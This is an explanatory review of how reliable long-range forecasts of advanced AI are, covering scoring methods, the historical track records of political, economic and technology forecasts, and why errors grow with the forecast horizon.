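# How reliable are forecasts of the distant outcomes of advanced AI?

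## What is a distant AI forecast, and how is its reliability measured?

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects that use will have. Forecasters survey researchers, pool crowd predictions from public websites and prediction markets, or extend measured trends in computing power and test scores. They give a date, a probability that something happens by a given year, or a range for a quantity such as economic growth. Governments, investors and AI companies consult these forecasts when they plan, though people disagree about whether to rely on the more distant ones.

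The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in December 2026 has a horizon of six months if it is about a test score in June 2027, and more than seventy years if it is about the state of the world in 2100. A forecast counts as distant if its horizon is ten years or more.

Distant forecasts often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, or transformative AI, which is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Neither term has one agreed definition, and the choice of definition can change the forecast date considerably. In early 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI around 2033, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and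 colleagues, 2026). Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and its human authors checked it. The Metaculus questions set a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which an AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert gave 2050. Some of the 17-year gap probably comes from the different definitions rather than from different views of how fast AI is progressing.

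### Capability, use and effect

Forecasts of advanced AI can be about what it can do, how it is used, or how it affects society, and people often confuse the three. AGI describes a capability, while transformative AI describes an effect on society. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because they are forecasting different things.

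Use of AI can trail far behind its capabilities, as it has in American businesses. In May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, with 80% success. Yet from December 2025 to May 2026, the share of US businesses that had used AI for any purpose in the previous two weeks stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. Even a perfect forecast of the models' abilities would therefore have needed a separate forecast of business use.

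Knowing how much people use AI doesn't tell us its effect either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they took up successive generations of AI coding tools. Coding activity rose by 180% in total, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app usage. They think releases rose less than coding activity because people still have to do the other steps between writing code and releasing a product, and those steps slow the whole process.

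A well-known failed forecast confused two targets, AI's capabilities and their effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the US has instead grown by about 10%. Reading scans is only one part of the job, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Demand for health care also grew, which a forecast about image recognition wouldn't cover. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis. If so, his forecast was about capability, and his advice about training radiologists didn't follow from it.

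History is a poor guide to how long the gaps between capability, use and effect will last. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but they also point out that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption.

Experts disagree about the consequences of advanced AI even when they assume the same capabilities. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI specialists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On that assumption, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. The researchers attributed more of the economists' disagreement about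 long-run outcomes to beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than to beliefs about how soon such AI would exist.

### Resolving and scoring a forecast

A forecast question resolves when its outcome is known and somebody can score the forecast. Some AI questions resolve easily. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest task time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The time horizon is a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which anyone can check against METR's figures in January 2027.

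The same panel's AGI question, by contrast, resolves if more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The experts were therefore forecasting a future vote, which can only be held if somebody keeps the panel running for decades.

The measure used to check a forecast can also change before the forecast comes due, even within a couple of years and on a survey with a simple yes-or-no question. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function. A forecast of business AI use made a year earlier would have been checked against answers to a different question when it came due.

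Once a question resolves, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 10% scores 0.81 (0.9 squared) if the event happens and 0.01 (0.1 squared) if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. The last column of the table gives the average score over many events that each really have a 10% chance.

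| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

A forecaster gets the best average score by honestly stating the true chance, whatever it is. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so any other forecast makes the average score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

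The formula also has a serious weakness for judging forecasts of catastrophes, because it barely penalizes forecasters who treat an unlikely event as impossible. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. A forecaster who knows this and says 1% will have an average score of 0.0099, while one who says 0% will average 0.0100. And the forecaster who says 0% will have the better score every time the event doesn't happen.

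Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10% will happen. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days given 50%. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively, because the Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another.

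A score means little without a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster must beat to show skill. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) describes the baseline as a lazy forecaster, and the usual skill score is the improvement over the baseline's score, divided by the baseline's score. Suppose the answer to one in ten of the questions in a tournament is yes. Answering 10% to every question would average 0.09, so a forecaster who also averages 0.09 has shown no skill, even though that score is much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

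Short-range forecasts of AI use are already checked this way. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reports that in the third quarter of 2023 US businesses expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 the expected and actual shares were about a percentage point apart. Unlike people forecasting 2060, the firms had a new result to learn from every few months.

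### How many outcomes a check needs

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, which looks very poor. But the forecast may still have been accurate, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

A single outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. If one said 1% and the other said 30%, and the event happens, the odds shift thirty to one towards the second. With rare events, though, we nearly always observe that nothing happened. If the forecasters said 1% and 3%, that outcome shifts the odds towards the first by only 0.99 to 0.97, which is almost no evidence.

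So how many cases would it take to tell a true rate of 1% from one of 3%? NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a formula for a similar problem, the share of defective parts on a production line. Take 1% as the rate under test. Accept a 5% risk of rejecting it when it is true, counting errors in both directions, and ask for an 80% chance of noticing if the real rate is 3%. The number of cases needed is then

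N = [(1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.02]²

which comes to 287. A correction that NIST also gives raises it to 337, and starting from 3% and trying to detect 1% takes 437. These figures are rough, because the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when events are few. Among 287 cases one would expect about three events at a rate of 1% and about nine at 3%, so the verdict hangs on half a dozen events.

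The difference between a 1% and a 3% chance of human extinction matters. But while a factory can supply 287 comparable parts to test, there are no resolved cases of AGI or human extinction. AGI would arrive only once, if at all. Extinction is even harder to test, because the only outcome anyone could ever record is that it hasn't happened.

A partial solution is to test the forecaster instead of the forecast. If a person answers 300 different questions, we can check how often the events they gave a 3% chance came true. Superforecasters earned their name through top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions due within about a year. Most of the superforecasters Karger and colleagues surveyed had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Earlier research found that such people stayed accurate over several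 years, which would be hard to explain by luck.

We can't tell from forecasters' track record whether their skill carries over to a question about AI in 2070. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term, precise questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on long-term, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject well but have no track record on AGI. Nobody has evidence on which group deserves more weight.

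### Model opacity and company secrecy

Knowing how a thing works can sometimes substitute for a track record. Engineers can estimate what load a new bridge will bear because they understand steel and have the bridge's drawings. AI forecasters don't have enough of either kind of knowledge, because of model opacity and company secrecy. Model opacity is the lack of an account of how an AI model's internal workings produce its abilities and behaviour. Company secrecy is when AI companies withhold facts that outside forecasters need, such as unreleased models, training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) and the companies' internal use of their own AI. Open-weight models are still opaque, even though their developers publish the billions of numbers that make up the model for anyone to download and inspect. A company could end its secrecy by publishing what it knows, but model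 opacity limits the company's own staff as well, and only research can reduce it. Secrecy is also much easier to measure. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record for 62 selected AI systems. All 35 of the open-weight systems had an estimate of training compute. Of the 27 closed ones, 19 had none, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026.

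## How accurate have long-range forecasts been in other fields?

Nobody can score forecasts about AI in 2060 yet, but people have been making forecasts about politics, economics and technology for decades, and many of those can now be checked. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this record for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that we can learn very little from the old forecasting exercises.

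Vague wording makes some long-range forecasts hard to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000, but it's unclear whether a chess program would count. Another from that year was that weather forecasts would become reliable between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers checking it found two sources with different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

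Forecasters also rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration, and most exercises had no baseline. Forecasters had little reason to try hard, since Muehlhauser found no sign that the organisers of even the best-known exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts to avoid some of these problems, but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

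### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. In the 1980s Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts, and in 2005 he published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts about countries inside and outside their own fields, usually 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. They chose from fixed answers, so Tetlock could work out what a random guesser would score. One question, for example, was whether a country's defence spending, as a share of its budget, would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years.

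The experts beat random guessing, but they struggled to forecast better in their own fields than people from other fields did. They also had trouble beating base rates (how often such things usually happen) when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

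The project provides little evidence about whether anyone can forecast politics more than five years ahead, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that nobody can. Tetlock encouraged that reading when he wrote in 2015 that accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". But when the 2005 book appeared, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. The book's "long-term" forecasts mostly looked three to five years ahead, and Muehlhauser found that their scores were closer to the short-term ones than he had assumed.

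By 2022 the 25-year forecasts had reached their end dates, and Tetlock and colleagues scored them on two subjects: which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which would have their borders changed or lose a region to secession. Thirteen people had answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 had answered both sets in 1997. The forecasters considered 21 nuclear candidates each time and 40 possible border changes, spending about a minute on each country. The table gives their average Brier scores. The baseline assigns every case the frequency with which change actually occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

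| Subject and forecast horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

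At 25 years, the nuclear experts' score was half the baseline's. For forecasts about borders, both groups improved on the baseline by about a third at 10 years but only by about an eighth at 25. Expertise didn't improve the border forecasts at any time range.

Brier scores get worse with distance partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers' reply to commentators, uses a measure that avoids this problem. It compares a country that changed with one that didn't, and counts how often the forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The nuclear experts' rate barely fell, from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while non-experts' fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, forecasters' rate fell from 86% to 75%.

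The study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best evidence that people can forecast anything political 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in the period. On average, the experts gave each of them a 71% to 75% chance of doing so within 25 years, and the non-experts gave them 51% to 54%. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance, but Iran hasn't tested a weapon. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if it had, and the experts still scored better than the non-experts.

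They also chose the subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. They wanted variables that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they say the questions were easy and the period calm. The study shows that some political outcomes can be predicted 25 years ahead, but it does not show how common such outcomes are.

In 1997 the researchers also asked about nuclear war. The proliferation experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, and the others said 13%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. A single war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts the worse Brier score over the two dates that have come due (0.85 against 0.73). The experts' better record also doesn't help us judge the forecasts for more distant dates, because both groups put the chance at about 30% by 2047 and about 40% by 2097.

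Larger collections of forecasts exist, but they cover shorter periods. In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, most forecasts were for events one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reports that the project's ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that distance, and about as well as they did four months before the close. That is encouraging, but a year is much shorter than the ten years or more that long-range forecasts cover.

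In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous analyst niplav examined about 45,000 predictions from each of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, with ranges of up to ten years. On any one question, later predictions were generally more accurate than earlier ones. But predictions on questions that took longer to resolve were no less accurate than those on quick ones, and may have been slightly more accurate, probably because people ask different things about the next decade than about next month. Comparing short-range with long-range accuracy can therefore be very misleading if the questions differ in difficulty.

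### Economic averages over 10, 25 and 50 years

Economists have much longer records. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested statistical models on 136 data series of roughly 150 years each. The series covered ten economic measures, each in 7 to 18 countries. Starting with 48 years of data, they used each model to forecast a range for the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. The ranges were supposed to contain the actual average 68% of the time.

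They tried six models, and the three simplest are versions of one formula:

x(t) = m + r × (x(t−1) − m) + random shock

Here x(t) is this year's value, m is the long-run average, and r is the share of last year's deviation from the average that carries over into this year. If r is 0, each year's value varies randomly around the average, regardless of last year's value. If r is 1, m drops out and the value moves randomly from last year's value, which is called a random walk. The model in between, AR(1), estimates r from the data. The table shows how often the ranges contained the real average, as a median across the series.

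| Kind of variable | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to an average | Fresh draws | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Returns to an average | AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Returns to an average | Random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Drifts | Fresh draws | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Drifts | AR(1) | 55% | 40% | 31% |
| Drifts | Random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |

The AR(1) model and one of the more complex models were well calibrated at 10 and 25 years for variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth in output per person, productivity growth, inflation and population growth. The random walk did best for variables that drift, such as interest rates and real exchange rates, but its 25-year results varied a lot. For the middle half of the series, its forecast ranges contained the actual average between 39% and 84% of the time. The authors judged it acceptable at 25 years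 partly because of a further check on the whole spread of its forecasts. They found no model well calibrated at 50 years.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be imprecise here. At 25 years, the random walk's ranges for drifting variables were typically more than six times as wide as those of the fresh-draws model. Choosing the wrong model can also make forecasts unreliable. Forecasts that assumed interest rates return quickly to a fixed average would have had 10-year ranges that missed the actual rate about 87% of the time.

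The 50-year result is weak evidence in either direction, because 150 years of data contain only two separate 50-year test periods after the first 48 years. Wars and depressions also hit many of these countries at once, so the 136 series amount to far fewer than 136 independent tests.

### Technology forecasts

Published accuracy scores for long-range technology forecasts range from 14% to about 80%, mostly because researchers counted different things as success. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources, which were mostly from the 1990s and included a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, with partial credit allowed, and the average accuracy was 76%.

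A forecast counted as fully correct if the technology existed anywhere in the world as a tested system, a commercial product or an experimental deployment, even if armies weren't using it widely. The authors excluded forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they treated statements that a technology might be possible as predictions that it would exist. They didn't count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, and they call this omission a profound limitation.

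The 76% has no baseline either. Every forecast on the list said that something would exist, so a person who answered yes to all 81 would also have scored 76%. The forecasters deserve some credit for writing a list that turned out mostly true, but they would have scored higher with a more cautious list.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test that scored timing. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a 1980 forecast that a device would arrive in 2000 succeeded if the device arrived between 1994 and 2006. By this test, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did, even though they were allowed larger errors.

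Fye and colleagues also found that expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. This suggests that people can know a lot about what technology will eventually do and still be poor at predicting when. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay on past predictions, also suggests that futurists were far better at predicting what would be technically feasible than at predicting timing or long-term social consequences.

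Accuracy also varies by subject. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technology averaged 87%, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Richard Albright found a similar gap in 2002, when he scored forecasts for the year 2000 from a 1967 book by Kahn and Wiener. He judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. He suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

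In another study, forecasters predicted in 1981 how mental health care would change by 2011. They said that nine developments would occur and nine wouldn't, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

### The dispute over futurists

In 2022 two writers reached opposite conclusions about people who make broad predictions for a living. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) had the research group Arb score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technology and weren't famous merely for having been right. He concluded that they did about as well as one would expect of a thoughtful person trying something difficult.

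In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu scored predictions by futurists he took from a list on Wikipedia. He rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku's 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon's 10%. Several other futurists had made too few checkable predictions to score.

Scoring leaves a lot of room for judgment. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu scored the list Diamandis cited and got 7%. Scorers can also be too harsh. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and a reader of Karnofsky's post objected when this was marked wrong. The prediction was true of astronauts, but the scorer perhaps took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people.

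Luu's explanation of why the futurists failed is more useful than his percentages. Many of them applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to every subject without knowing much about it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual rise at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the US. Dixon correctly predicted that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them.

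The people Luu found more accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders writing about the internet in the 1990s, knew their subjects in depth. He admits he picked them from memory, which could bias the comparison. Some of them also looked only five to ten years ahead.

Neither side can settle the question with hit rates, because without stated probabilities or a baseline we can't tell how hard the predictions were to get right. Karnofsky also thinks forecasts of transformative AI are probably more reliable than the science fiction writers' predictions, because the AI forecasts draw on surveys and several separate lines of argument. Luu replies that some of the newer work uses the futurists' old methods and adds probabilities, which don't help if the reasoning behind them is poor.

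### What the predictable cases have in common

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist who commented on Tetlock's study, suggested that whether something can be forecast far ahead depends on its "causal regularity". Tetlock and colleagues explain that a country needs the technical and economic means to build nuclear weapons, and leaders who think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. An expert can check these conditions country by country. Borders change for many different reasons, so knowing why one border moved does little to help an expert predict the next change. Causal regularity could also explain why computers were easier to forecast than other technologies, and why the economic models worked on variables that kept behaving as they had before.

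AI partly resembles the predictable cases. Old technology forecasts did best in computing because it has become cheaper for decades, and AI hardware shares that trend. A forecast that AI will have some clearly defined ability by a late date is also the kind that the forecasters Kott and Perconti studied often got right.

Forecasting the arrival of AGI differs from forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1988 several countries had built them, so experts knew what building one required, but there is no agreed list of what AGI requires. The effects of advanced AI on society look more like border changes, since they depend on many decisions by companies, governments and voters, and expertise didn't improve forecasts of border changes.

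The economic evidence is harder to apply. Simple models gave reasonable 25-year ranges for growth over 150 years that included electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. That is a reason to doubt forecasts of growth far outside the historical range. But the models assume that the economy will keep working roughly as it has, and people who expect transformative AI expect that to change. We can't settle this disagreement from the past record, although the record does mean that people who expect such a change need a strong argument for why AI will cause it when earlier technologies didn't.

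Forecasts for the most distant dates have no track record. The longest forecasts scored in these technology and political studies covered 33 years, while a forecast about 2100 has to cover 74. Tetlock's 1997 question about nuclear war within a century is a rare example of a comparable forecast with a plan for scoring it, which is due to happen in 2097.

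## Why do errors grow with the forecast horizon?

A forecast about 2100 should be less accurate than a forecast about next year, partly for reasons that apply to anything that grows at a roughly steady rate, such as the power of computer chips. Random events push the growing quantity off its path and it doesn't return, and the forecaster never knows the true growth rate.

### Small errors that add up

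Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this into a formula. They worked with the logarithm of a technology's cost, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes. Each year the logarithm y changes by a fixed amount μ, the growth rate, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. They are permanent, so if a shortage leaves the price 10% above its path this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

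A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, and assumes that this rate will continue. After t years the error is

error = t × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of t new shocks

The new shocks are independent of each other, so their variances add up to tσ². The average of m past changes misses the true μ by an amount with variance σ²/m, and multiplying that miss by t multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are also independent, so we can add the two parts:

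variance of the error = σ² × (t + t²/m)

Suppose we have six yearly changes to learn from and σ is 0.3, close to what Farmer and Lafond measured for hard disk drives (0.32) and laser diodes (0.29). The last column of the table gives one standard error, the typical size of the error, as a factor rather than a logarithm.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from the growth rate | One standard error |
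|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | factor of 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.50 | factor of 4.7 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 6.00 | factor of 16 |

If the ten-year forecast is 100, the real value has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 21 and 470. This assumes we know σ. If we have to estimate it from the same six changes, the ten-year factor rises to about 7.4.

After year six, uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more to the forecast error than new shocks do. A longer history would reduce that uncertainty, as long as the growth rate has been the same throughout. But even a forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly would have a standard error of a factor of 2.6 at ten years.

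Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only six years of cost data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good years tend to follow good years, which the formula ignores. Adding a parameter for this tendency gave a close match, but they had chosen its value to fit the errors, and the value estimated from the technologies' own records was much lower. The test is therefore better evidence for how fast errors grow than for how large they are.

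Farmer and Lafond's test may make the forecasting method look more accurate than it is, because they kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. This excluded 13 others, including crude oil and nuclear power. They also had far less data for the longest forecasts, and progress over those horizons tended to be a bit slower than forecast.

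Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also improve more erratically, which suggests that forecasts of AI may be less reliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. None of the 53 technologies improved that fast. If Farmer and Lafond's pattern held at that speed, σ would be about 0.85 and the ten-year standard error would be a factor of about 80. The pattern may well not hold, since Cunningham and colleagues describe this progress as smooth so far.

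Basing forecasts on a cause of progress instead of on time may not make them more accurate. Experience curves predict a technology's cost from how much of it the world has produced. In the tests reported in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors were similar in size to those of simple time trends and nearly always had the same sign.

### Chains of conditions

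Many forecasts about AI depend on several things happening. If an outcome needs five independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% a step it is 33%, and at 70% it is 17%. Two forecasters who differ by only ten percentage points on each step therefore differ by a factor of nearly two on the outcome. More distant outcomes usually need more steps. With ten steps, the chances are 35%, 11% and 3%, so the same disagreement per step changes the forecast by a factor of three to four.

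In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten conditions that would all have to hold for AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Among these, they gave a 60% chance that someone would invent the algorithms, 16% that running costs would fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person, 46% that chip and power production would grow enough, and 70% that war wouldn't derail progress. The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The judges of the contest they entered put the chance between 10% and 45%.

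Forecasters can disagree this much about the outcome while disagreeing much less about each step. Across ten steps, an average probability of 58% per step gives Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' answer, 79% gives 10%, and 92% gives 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees low odds "by construction". They defend their chain by saying that they considered other paths to the same outcome and estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

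Multiplying the chances of several steps understates the chance that all of them happen if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose five steps each have a 95% chance if AI turns out to be easy and a 65% chance if it turns out to be hard, and that easy and hard are equally likely. Each step then has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 44% rather than the 33% we would get by treating them as independent. Someone who has watched four steps succeed should give the fifth about 90%, because AI has probably turned out to be easy. In the extreme case, where all five steps are really the same question, the chance of all five is 80%.

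The statistician Nate Silver seems to have made this mistake in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. The page *Multiple stage fallacy* on the reference website Arbital argues that the original 2% may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. The mistake was to think that Trump would still have only even odds at the next stage after winning four.

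Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that success in building AGI would make war and heavy regulation more likely, so they gave lower odds of avoiding them than they would have otherwise.

A chain of stages also gives a wrong estimate if some of the stages aren't necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. If there are three independent routes to an outcome, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 70%. But if all three depend on the same unsolved problem, having three routes adds very little to the chance of the outcome, and treating them as independent gives a number that is too high.

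So people can get very different results from similar chains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into a series of premises and reached 5%. A reviewer, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which makes 77%, and thought that was a bit low. Breaking the risk into premises helps the two of them see which ones to argue about, though multiplying the probabilities didn't cause their disagreement and can't settle it.

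Forecasts of quantities have the same problem as forecasts of events. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecast how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a personality, which might make them candidates for moral concern. He thought present trends could be extended to 2030 without too much doubt. But the number in 2035 depends on what happens by 2030, and the number in 2040 depends on what happens by 2035. He concluded that there could be billions of such systems by 2050, but his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude.

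### When AI changes its own rate of progress

Farmer and Lafond's formula allows for an unknown growth rate but assumes that it stays constant. AI could change that rate by doing AI research. Older technologies also contributed to their own improvement, since engineers use computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the work. That is now changing. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI was doing 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August it was doing 26%.

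Whether this speeds up progress depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists summarise that with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the next doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, it takes the same time, and if r is below 1, it takes longer.

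The table shows how much efficiency would grow in the simplest version of this model, which assumes no duplicated effort or other bottlenecks. In all three cases, efficiency doubles in the first year.

| Years from the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 3.6 times | 4 times | 4.4 times |
| 5 | 14 times | 32 times | 113 times |
| 10 | 70 times | 1,024 times | no finite answer |

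When r is 1.2, the formula reaches infinity after about nine years. That can't happen, so something missing from the model would have to slow progress before then. The three cases are so close at two years that ordinary noise would hide the difference, but they diverge widely by year ten.

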